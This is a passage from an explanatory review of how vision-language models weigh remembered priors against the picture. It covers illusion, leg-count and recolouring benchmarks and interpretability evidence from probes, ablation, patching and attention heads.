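Altering the picture reduced GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the picture was a famous illusion. Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio well above 1 as memory overriding the image, a ratio near 1 as competition between the two, and a ratio below 1 as typically a sign of weak visual processing.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
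|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

The multiplier is a reasonable summary for GPT-5, but a low value is very hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues take 0.13 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B as a sign of weak vision and 0.23 in Claude Haiku 4.5 as a sign that it relies on the current picture more than on memory, but the ratio can't distinguish between these explanations. The wording of the questions could also explain the Qwen model's low value. Across the wider set of pictures, it gave the same reply to the two opposite questions in 46.82% of pairs, so much of its trouble was with the wording and not the image.

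Haiku's results on the Ebbinghaus figure also count against the flattering reading. It was right about 96% of the altered pictures, the best score of any model, but wrong about all of the originals. A model that answered "different" every time would score about the same. Without the rings, Haiku correctly judged 64% of the equal pairs to be equal, so the rings made it more likely to answer "different", much as they do with people. The picture therefore affected its answer, but responding to the rings is not the same as measuring the circles inside them.

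The averages are no better as a guide. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.09% over original and altered illusions, though one nearly always gave the standard answer and the other did so about half the time. Any model whose verdict does not depend on whether the picture is an original will average about 50%, provided it answers the paired questions consistently. For example, a model that always says "same" scores 100% on originals and 0% on altered illusions, while one that says "same" to a random 45% of pictures scores 45% and 55%. Eleven of the fifteen models averaged between 46% and 49%. Inconsistent pairs count as errors, which lowers the average and could hide some real ability, but these results give little evidence that the models could tell an altered illusion from an original.

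The formula also takes the absolute value of each change, so it treats a rise the same as a fall. Among the older models that Sun and colleagues tested on size illusions, GPT-4o fell from 70.25% on original pictures to 20.50% on altered ones, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 19.83% to 66.94%. GPT-4o's multiplier is 1.04 and GPT-4o-mini's is 1.15. Taken at face value, these multipliers mean that memory interfered slightly more with GPT-4o-mini, even though it rarely gave the remembered answer.

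A simpler comparison avoids most of these problems by using only altered pictures and comparing accuracy with and without the famous pattern. The pattern lowered accuracy by about 48 percentage points for GPT-5, 22 for Opus 4.1 and 11 for Haiku 4.5, but did not lower it for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This drop is still not a pure measure of memory, because the rings could also disturb the visual comparison.

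The results from the graded alterations are puzzling. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength, as expected if the image did not affect its answers. But its accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger, even though a larger difference should be easier to detect. Without an explanation for that drop, it is difficult to conclude much from the curves.

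### Telling GPT-5 to ignore what it knows

If memory is overriding the image, an instruction to disregard memory might help. Sun and colleagues added one for the size illusions, telling models to set aside world knowledge and typical patterns and to judge only by "direct visual perception of the image". For GPT-5, the effect was enormous:

| Pictures | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
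|---|---|---|
| Altered illusions | 1.98% | 65.95% |
| Original illusions | 98.35% | 14.05% |
| Altered controls | 59.92% | 65.37% |
| Original controls | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rose by 64 points on altered illusions but fell by 84 on the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 has enough visual ability when it does not rely on a remembered template, but lacks a way to balance that ability with memory.

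The first half of the table supports a weaker conclusion. Before the instruction, GPT-5 said "same" to almost everything, and afterwards it mostly did not. Its average over originals and altered pictures fell from 50.2% to 40.0%, so it became no better at telling them apart. But the 64-point gain on altered pictures shows that the earlier 2% was not a fixed limit of GPT-5's vision, since changing the wording was enough to stop it from giving the standard answer most of the time.

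The controls, which leave out the rings and arrowheads, are better evidence of ability. Without any instruction to ignore parts of the image, GPT-5 recognised every equal pair in them and about 60% of the unequal ones. With the instruction, it still recognised every equal pair, so the instruction alone did not make it answer "different". The rings and arrowheads must have pushed it towards that answer on the originals.

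One possible reason is that the instruction changed the question. A person who goes strictly by appearance will say that the Ebbinghaus circles differ in size. GPT-5 may have done something similar, either because its visual processing is subject to the illusion or because it remembered what people report seeing.

Qwen3-VL-32B is a clearer example of a model not using an ability it had. On the altered controls, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 15.62% to 55.70%, and its score on the original controls stayed perfect. It had been missing differences it could detect, and memory of a famous illusion can't explain this because the controls don't contain one.

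### How things look and how they are

Newer models do respond to the difference between appearance and fact. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without extended thinking. Asked which line is "actually" longer, Sonnet gave the answer the illusion suggests less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. Asked which line looks longer, the models did give the illusion's answer, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. In that case they gave it 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and whether it used extended thinking.

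Some of these answers depended on the picture. Watanabe reversed the arrowheads or rings so that the illusion favoured the other side, and checked whether the answers changed too. When Sonnet with thinking named a side, it chose the one the illusion favoured 85% of the time, even after the prompt had stated the truth. On the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, it did so every time. A model that had only memorised "the top line looks longer" could not change its answer to match the reversed figure.

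The model could still have combined the picture with memory, by identifying which arrowheads each line had and then recalling how people see such lines. Watanabe acknowledges that his data cannot rule this out, and his results for other figures make this explanation more plausible. The Kanizsa figure consists of discs with missing wedges that together suggest a triangle. When Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, so that people would no longer see a triangle, the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. They also said that a version of the Ouchi pattern moved or shimmered after he removed the feature responsible for the effect.

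The "actually" results don't show whether the newest models still have GPT-5's problem, because none of the illusion pictures contained a real difference. The real differences, of 10%, were all in control pictures without the arrowheads or rings, where Sonnet found them at least 99% of the time. A model that recognised each famous figure and replied "same" would get a perfect score on the illusions. To repeat the VI-Probe test, someone would have to draw unequal circles inside the rings.

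### Extra legs, stripes and ears

The three-legged birds and five-legged mammals in *Vision Language Models are Biased* come from a set of seven tests. The others include Adidas-like logos with four stripes, flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with a missing piece and game boards with an extra row. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 6.13% on logos. Across the tests, 75.70% of their answers about the altered pictures would have been right for the normal version. When asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, the models correctly said "no" 25.11% of the time.

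GPT-5, tested later, did better on average, at 30.72%, but its accuracy varied widely by task. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.72% of the time and legs 4.76% of the time.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and asked 16 models to choose the correct count from four options. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. When people looked at each picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones, behind the much smaller open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. The models answered without extended reasoning, which added an average of 3.8 points in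 four models that could use it.

On altered pictures, 77% of errors were the normal count. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models must be favouring knowledge over what they see, because models that simply could not count would spread their errors over many numbers. But "four" is the best guess for a model that cannot make out how many legs a dog has, so errors will cluster on the normal count whether the model saw the fifth leg and overruled it or never made it out.

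### Could the models have counted correctly?

One experiment in *Vision Language Models are Biased* gave o4-mini, a reasoning model, an example of a four-legged animal, an example of a five-legged one, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the normal count fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. Most of the model's answers were now other wrong numbers, so its bias toward the normal count had not been its only problem.

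GPT-4.1 did much better with the same help, going from 9.52% to 60.81%. But when a prompt describes a five-legged animal and then indicates that the next one is also unusual, a model can answer "five" without using the image. That answer would be correct for the five-legged mammals that made up about three quarters of the animals in the test.

The legs were visible enough for Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained specifically to count, to be right about 74.36% of the animals. Larger general-purpose models therefore failed on pictures that a small specialised model could usually get right. We cannot tell from this whether they failed to detect the legs or detected them but failed to use that information.

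Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used examples more carefully. They built five tasks, on leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, the direction objects face and objects' relative positions. Each task includes normal pictures and altered ones, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. A model saw up to 32 solved examples before the test picture. The researchers balanced the examples' right answers as far as possible, so a model could not do well by copying the most common answer.

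With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. GPT-5, by contrast, traded 64 points for 84. If the examples had only taught the Qwen models to avoid the normal answer, their accuracy on normal pictures would have collapsed. It did fall by 6 to 7 points on the counting task, so the examples may have taught a little avoidance, but the gain on altered animals was around 30 points. A few examples cannot teach a model to see legs, so these models must already have had that ability without using it.

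The ability had limits, and the examples did not extend them. The examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. With plain shapes, where no memory could interfere, examples gave inconsistent results for counts from 8 to 16, and they made the model worse at 10 and 15. Both explanations of a wrong "four" are therefore true of some pictures. Wang and colleagues' method can help tell which applies. If examples fix the error without harming the normal cases, the model could already see the evidence.

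Instructions alone help much less with counting than they did with illusions. Telling the models in *Vision Language Models are Biased* to answer only from what is visible raised their average by 1.87 points. When Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some images had unrealistic counts, the gain was 4.3 points.

### Blue strawberries and giant flies

The results are almost the reverse for recoloured objects. Golovanevsky and colleagues built a dataset, Visual CounterFact, from things that have a well-known colour or size. For the colour test, they asked a model which common colours were least likely for each object and recoloured the object in one of them, avoiding near misses such as orange for red. For the size test, they paired objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold, such as a fly and a strawberry, and resized them so that the fly was larger. The dataset has 575 normal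 and 575 recoloured pictures for the colour test, and 877 normal and 877 resized pictures for the size test.

In tests of three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, memory had very little effect on answers about colour and relative size. When asked what colour "this" strawberry was, for example, the models were right for 82% to 84% of the recoloured objects and 82% to 87% of the normal ones. Most of the errors were disagreements over shades, such as gold and orange. On relative size, the models scored 82% to 94% on the altered pictures and 88% to 98% on the normal ones.

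The models had trouble when they were supposed to use memory. The researchers showed the blue strawberry again and asked what colour most strawberries are. Accuracy was only 38% to 47%, although the same models scored 84% to 87% on this question when the strawberry in the picture was red. Usually they gave the colour in the picture. (Their internal activations suggest that the remembered colour was often ahead for a while before the picture's colour overtook it.)

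The same thing happens with whole scenes. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave two models the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the" to continue. Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma 3 gave it practically 100%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "sun" became the likelier word in both models, and "moon" fell to 17% and 0.02%. Across more than 400 such scenes, the common-sense word remained likelier than the picture's word in only about a quarter of cases, even though the researchers had chosen sentences that normally lead to the common-sense word.

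### Why memory wins in one test and the picture in another

| Altered feature | Models | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic illusions | GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% |
| Number of legs | Average of five | 100% | 2.1% |
| Number of various parts | Average of sixteen | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Colour of an object | Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Relative size of two objects | Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.2% | 94.0% |

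Differences between the models used in the tests explain little of the contrast. Smaller models may have weaker memories to overcome, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is slightly newer than the Qwen model in the table and the same size, got 0.18% of the altered leg counts right.

Colour is not special either. Relative size is one of the features on which models followed the image over memory, and the Ebbinghaus illusion also involves relative size. In VI-Probe, the famous pattern lowered the Anthropic models' accuracy by 25.8 points on length and 2.1 on colour, but lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 1.1 points on length and 10.4 on colour.

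A more likely reason is the size of the change. Turning a strawberry blue alters nearly every patch it occupies, and a fly larger than a strawberry is hard to miss. An extra leg or stripe affects only a few patches, and two slightly unequal circles may differ by a thin rim. Alzahrani and colleagues found a related pattern in their counts. The models gave the normal number 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, but only 22% to 36% of the time when an extra part was there to see.

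The size of the change cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 detected most of the unequal circles once the rings were gone. Familiarity also seems to matter, and the evidence suggests that it comes more from the picture than from the question's wording. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, accuracy hardly changed, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised it by 4.3 points. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and more than halved the share of normal answers. Part of that gain may come from having less to search through, as with the crops in Mandela-Bench. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, an entry in a 2026 competition on illusions, applied this idea by weakening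 the misleading surroundings before the model received the picture.

Strawberries are also familiar, but photographs of them vary widely, and no caption determines what colour the next one will be. The Ebbinghaus figure, however, looks much the same everywhere and comes with one standard question and one standard answer. This plausibly makes the remembered answer much stronger, although none of these studies measured how often the figures occur in training data.

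Models can fail in the same way without any memory of the subject. One test in *Vision Language Models are Biased* used newly invented grids in which the number of dots or marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and over half of their errors were the number that would have fit the pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids, so the number they expected came from the rest of the image. A model that ignores a detail may therefore still base its answer on the image around it.

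The wording of the question also matters, as the difference between "this strawberry" and "most strawberries" shows. "What colour is this?" refers to the picture and leaves the answer open, whereas "Are the two circles the same size?" nearly repeats the question that usually accompanies the illusion. The form of the reply seems to matter less, since the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested did about as badly when completing a sentence (46.8%) as when choosing from a list (49.5%).

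The same model can rely on memory more in some domains than in others, even when the questions are similar. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on altered pictures from five domains. It was right 15.1% of the time on counting and 85.1% of the time on industrial pictures, where it did better than on the unaltered originals. A single figure for how much a model relies on memory would hide these differences between domains.

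In the made-up example with points, the image and the prior each add to a word's score. A blue surface might add many points and a thin rim very few, while the prior might add far more for a famous diagram than for a fruit. To test this, experimenters would have to vary these factors separately in the same models. They could shift a strawberry from red towards blue and enlarge one circle, both in small steps, place each in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and record where the answer changes. Visual CounterFact deliberately left out the small steps. Passing it shows that a drastic colour change affects a model's answer, but the model might still call a slightly orange strawberry red, because that picture gives much weaker evidence against the prior.

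## What do a model's internal activations show?

A model's answer alone cannot show whether "red" came from the picture of a strawberry or from the prior. If the model's weights are public, experimenters can look for more evidence in its activations, the vectors that its layers compute between input and answer. They may find that the vectors at some layer differ reliably between pictures of red and blue fruit. The model then contains information about the colour, but it might still have answered from the prior without using that information.

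### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To build one for colour, they could show a model 1,000 pictures of red and blue strawberries, save one layer's activation vector for each picture, and train the probe on 800 of the vectors. If the probe then gets the colour right for 95% of the other 200, that layer contains information about colour.

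The probe finds colour because someone trained it to, but the model's later layers may not use that information. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) gives an example from tasks in which a model had to pick out the items that belong to a solution. With eight candidates, probes ranked an item that belonged above one that did not 69% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes trained to predict from the same vectors whether the model would answer correctly scored only 52% to 61%.

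Ablation removes part of a model to see whether the output changes. Suppose a model answers "blue" for a blue strawberry, but answers "red" when experimenters set the output of one component to zero. This suggests the model needed that component to answer "blue". However, zero can be a very unusual value and may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to colour. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) therefore replaces vectors with an average over many images, which removes what is specific to one picture, and makes the same replacement at random positions as a control. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still normally use the removed component, because another component may take over.

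Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Experimenters run the model on a picture of a red strawberry and a picture of a blue one, with the same question. They then repeat the blue run, but at one layer they insert a vector from the red run and let the later layers run as usual. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", something in that vector affects the colour word. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) also inserts vectors from control pictures, to check that the answer moves towards the picture that supplied the vector and does not change just because something was replaced.

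Ablation and patching can support a causal claim, but only about the components and inputs the experimenters tested. A probe alone cannot support one, because it does not change the model's computation.

### Correct counts behind wrong answers

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applied probes and patching to the same failures, using 197 pairs of pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same count for the altered picture as for the normal one.

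The probes estimated the count from the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. For 49.8% of the altered pictures on which the model gave the usual count, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These models seem to have often counted the legs correctly and then given a different number.

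However, a probe could produce the right number even if the model never counted the legs. The altered birds in this collection tend to have three legs, so the probe could learn to output "three" whenever the activations indicate a bird and some sign of editing. The result shows only that the activations contain something correlated with the true count.

For the patching test, Zhou and colleagues copied the last position's vector from the altered picture's run into the normal picture's run, one layer at a time. They measured how much this raised the altered count's logit relative to the usual count's, logits being the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The gain was small through the middle layers and still 0.067 just before layer 27 of 36. It jumped to 0.223 at layer 27 and ended at 0.301.

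Zhou and colleagues conclude that the late states are the ones that affect the answer. At the last layer this must be true, because the vector there completely determines the next word. The final gain of 0.301 is therefore the average effect of switching from the normal picture to the altered one. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual count by $e^{0.301}$, or about 1.35. So the extra leg affected the output, but usually far too little to change the answer.

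The model may still have used the information in the middle layers, even though the swap had only a weak effect there. After the swap, later layers could still draw on the vectors at the image's positions, which came from the normal picture. The jump at layer 27 occurred in the attention step, which moves information between positions. We would expect this if the model moved the relevant information to the answer's position only at that layer.

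Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the Visual CounterFact pictures of recoloured objects. Depending on the model, the remembered colour finished ahead of the visible one in 4% to 42% of cases. From as early as a tenth of the way through the network, probes could identify the visible colour about equally well whichever of the two finished ahead. This was evidence against the researchers' expectation that the models might have encoded the visible colour poorly when the remembered one finished ahead.

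The gap between the two colours' final scores predicted which colour won far better than the strength of the early encoding did. This finding is much less informative, because the final scores determine the answer.

In the patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took vectors from the model's run on an ordinary picture and inserted them into its run on a recoloured one. Replacing the vectors at every position of a middle layer changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases. A high rate was almost guaranteed, because this replacement leaves the later layers with nothing from the recoloured picture, which in effect swaps one picture for the other.

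Replacing the activations at only some positions can show where a model stores the information that determines its answer. In nine models, tested on 100 pictures each, replacing only the image positions changed 51% to 84% of the answers. Replacing only the text positions changed at most 2%, and replacing the last position alone changed at most 1%. At that depth, the colour that determined the answer was still stored at the image positions. When a model answers "blue" about a blue banana, this is good causal evidence that it used the image. A patching experiment can easily miss such use if it tests only one set of positions.

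### The heads behind "usually"

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* looks for the parts of a model that determine whether its answer comes from the picture or from memory. The researchers tested five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters, from three families, on 467 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. They asked what colour each object is "here" and what colour it is "usually", and kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. For example, they kept a blue strawberry if the model answered "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second.

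The image is the same in both runs, so any difference in the model's activations comes from the question. The researchers concentrated on attention heads. Each layer has several of these, and each head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. They copied the output of one head at a time, at the last position, from the run on one question into the run on the other. Write $\Delta$ for the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the visible colour. The restoration score for a component $c$ is

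$$R(c) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(c) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

where the target is the run that receives the activation and the source is the run that supplies it. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 4 points in the "usually" run, and "blue" leads "red" by 6 in the "here" run. If copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run cuts the lead of "red" to 1 point, the score is $(1-4)/(-6-4) = 0.3$. That head closed 30% of the gap between the runs. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the patch reproduced the whole difference.

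Most heads scored close to zero. The researchers singled out the heads with the most extreme scores, which came to 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads, depending on the model. "Promoting" heads moved the answer towards that of the run they came from, and "suppressing" heads moved it the other way. The main ablation removed only the promoting heads, or 1.6% to 3.8% of the total, by setting their outputs to zero at the last position:

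| Model | Pictures kept | Heads removed | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

With a handful of attention heads removed, models shown a picture of a blue strawberry mostly answered "blue" when asked what colour strawberries usually are. They still answered "blue" when asked about the one in the picture. The researchers conclude that the models follow the picture by default and need these heads to answer from memory instead. Removing the suppressing heads had much less effect.

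Some models relied far more on a single head than other models did. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head flipped 58.7% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4%, and 85.5% of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed stayed the same no matter which single head was removed. Someone who removed Qwen2.5-VL's heads only one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them mattered much.

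The contrast between the last two columns of the table depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads. A head that copies the visible colour in the same way under both questions would produce the same output in both runs, so patching it would change nothing and the method would not select it. The small effect on "here" answers therefore does not mean that reading colour from the image requires few heads or none.

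As a check, the researchers also selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed. Removing these promoting heads flipped 40.6% of the "here" answers in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and only 1.4% of the "usually" answers, the opposite of the main result. LLaVA-NeXT (32.1% against 3.8%) and Qwen2.5-VL 7B (9.0% against 0.5%) showed the same reversal. In the two PaliGemma models, the "usually" answers still flipped more often. Removing a group of heads did not disrupt most of the "here" answers in either analysis, so it is reasonable to call those answers more robust. But in some models, a few heads clearly matter for reading the colour.

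The ablations also affected only the last position. Other components may have done most of the visual processing at the image's positions, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found the colour information, before information reaches the last position.

### Does the picture always win by default?

In a second test, the researchers used 42 odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Each model gave different answers to the two questions for between 17 and 33 of the scenes. The selection procedure again picked most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the newly selected group flipped 38.1% to 59.3% of the memory-based answers and 3.7% to 14.3% of the picture-based ones. In LLaVA-NeXT, which had only 21 usable scenes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the heads evidently do more than store colour names.

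Ortu and colleagues had found a similar division in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3 12B, using scenes like the wolf howling at the sun. In each model, they identified the 20 heads whose outputs most favoured the common-sense word ("moon") and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture ("sun"). Like the heads in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, these were mostly in the later layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 28% for the common-sense heads and 22% for the average head.

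They then changed how strongly these heads attended to each input. Strengthening the common-sense heads' attention to the text while weakening the picture heads' attention to the image raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of common-sense answers from 27% to 74%. The reverse change lowered it to 16%. In Gemma 3, the highest share was 83%. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Each intervention changed both groups, so these figures do not show how much either group contributed alone. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* gives better evidence of this because it removes one group and leaves the other in place.

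Ortu and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary questions about whether an object was present. Removing the image reduced accuracy to chance, but weakening the picture heads' attention to the image did not lower it. So the models needed the image for these questions but not those 20 heads, which seem to matter mainly when the picture conflicts with common sense. This makes it risky to apply findings from blue strawberries to red ones, where there is no conflict and the model may produce the word "red" in another way.

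The main experiment in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also covers only some conflicts. On the recoloured pictures, the models answered the "usually" question correctly only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time. The researchers had to exclude the rest, because an ablation cannot flip a memory-based answer that the model never gave. The results therefore apply only to pictures where the models answered correctly from memory. They also cover only single-word answers. The words in a long description may come from different sources, and none of these studies traced them.

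The conclusion "vision by default" also does not extend to all other kinds of picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "blue" about blue objects unless a few attention heads changed the answer. But when Zhou and colleagues added a leg to a pictured animal and asked about "this animal", the same model nearly always gave the usual number of legs. The model may default to whichever source, the image or prior knowledge, adds more to an answer's score, and a thin extra leg adds little.

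All of these experiments require access to a model's weights. Apart from the larger models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested, the evidence comes from open models of at most 12 billion parameters. People outside the companies that built GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do not know whether the heads in those models divide the work in the same way.

### Can a probe detect a mirage?

A mirage can occur even when the image is present, if the model describes the image without using it. *Mirage Probes* tries to detect such cases from the model's activations. To label the examples, the researchers compared the model's replies to benchmark questions with and without the image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if the reply without it gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts), and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said,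 without the image, that it was unsure or could not answer. They left out ambiguous cases.

To keep probes from learning differences between topics, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. For the same image, one wording sometimes led to a reply labeled mirage-like and another to a reply labeled non-mirage-like. They trained probes on such pairs of replies from two models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

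The researchers tried four kinds of probe. The first, a linear probe, computed a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's vector. The second was a small two-layer network, and the third was a linear probe that received the vectors from all layers at once. The fourth, the difference probe, received the activations with the image minus the activations without it. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on the words of the replies alone. The table gives accuracies on the three benchmarks with enough data, with probes trained on the reworded pairs using the main vectors that pass from layer to layer. Chance is 50%.

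| Classifier | Ovis: VQA-RAD | Ovis: MMMU-Pro | Ovis: MedXpertQA | Qwen: VQA-RAD | Qwen: MMMU-Pro | Qwen: MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Two-layer network | 72.2% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Linear, all layers | 67.0% | 58.2% | 52.0% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 50.6% |
| Difference | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
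| Words of the reply | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The difference probe reached 97% accuracy, but its task is much easier than the other probes' tasks. The researchers set the labels by comparing the run with the image to the run without it, and the difference probe receives activations from both runs. If a model answered in one run and declined in the other, its activations probably differed a great deal for that reason alone. The high accuracy therefore shows mainly that the probe could recover the comparison behind the labels. The probe would not help someone who has only the reply with the image.

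The ordinary linear probe uses only that reply, and its results are modest. On VQA-RAD, it beat the classifier that used only words by about 13 points in both models. Elsewhere its lead ranged from 1 to 12 points, and some of the datasets were tiny, with 18 examples in the reworded pairs for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

The researchers report somewhat higher accuracies from individual attention heads, up to 81% on VQA-RAD for the linear probe. These are the best test results among all the heads and attention outputs they tried. If someone tested 1,000 useless probes once each on 100 balanced examples, the best would get about 66% by luck. The researchers averaged over several splits, which reduces the inflation from picking the best result but doesn't remove it.

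Even a perfect probe for these labels would not reliably detect when a model ignores an image. A model whose reply is labeled mirage-like may still have used the image, and a model that admits an image is missing may still use it badly when it is there. The probe could be detecting how confidently the model answers a particular wording, which might affect both whether it declines to answer without the image and how it processes the question with one.

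The researchers also looked for the signal in the vision encoder and found none with any type of probe. This is expected for the reworded pairs, because both replies in a pair concern the same image. An encoder that does not receive the question will produce the same vectors for both, so no probe could separate them. The result for these pairs therefore does not show that the encoder works properly and the trouble starts later.

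*Mirage Probes* proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In a "textual bias" mirage, the model answers from the text without using anything visual. In a "spurious image" mirage, it builds something like an invented picture in its activations and answers from that. The second kind resembles the averaging over likely pictures that Ahmed and colleagues assumed.

The evidence for the distinction comes from differences between the benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like replies in VQA-RAD needed the image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the text of a question $Q$ helped Ovis to find the correct answer $a^*$, compared with the bare prompt $Q_\emptyset$, "What is the answer?":

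$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset).$$

On average, the question text made the correct answer more likely for MMMU-Pro (1.20) and MedXpertQA (0.30), but less likely for VQA-RAD (−0.41). The researchers reason that if the text of a VQA-RAD question gives so little help, a model that answers anyway must be drawing on an invented image. They suggest that the other benchmarks contain a mixture of answers based on the text and answers based on an invented image, which would make their mirages harder for a single probe to separate.

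This is a plausible guess with weak support. If mixing were the problem, training and testing probes only on questions that need the image should have helped, but for MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA those probes reached just 58%. A question can also make the correct answer less likely even if the model invents no picture, because the text associated with such questions may usually point to a wrong answer. The researchers call the two-part account a hypothesis and note that testing it would take interventions, which they did not perform. One such test would find a direction in the activations that represents a shadow on the left lung, reverse it in a model that has received no X-ray, and check whether the model then describes the shadow on the right lung.

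### Looking at the right region

Attention maps are probably the most tempting internal evidence. They show which patches of an image a model attended to, and a bright spot over the strawberry looks very much like proof that the model saw it. The map shows only part of what an attention head does, however. For each position, a head computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the information that the head extracts from position $j$, and the weights $a_j$ add up to 1. The map displays the weights. It does not show what the head extracted, or whether later layers used it.

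*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared where models attended with whether they answered correctly, using pictures on which people had marked the region containing the evidence. In the deeper layers, models attended to the marked region much more than to the rest of the picture, whether their answers were right or wrong.

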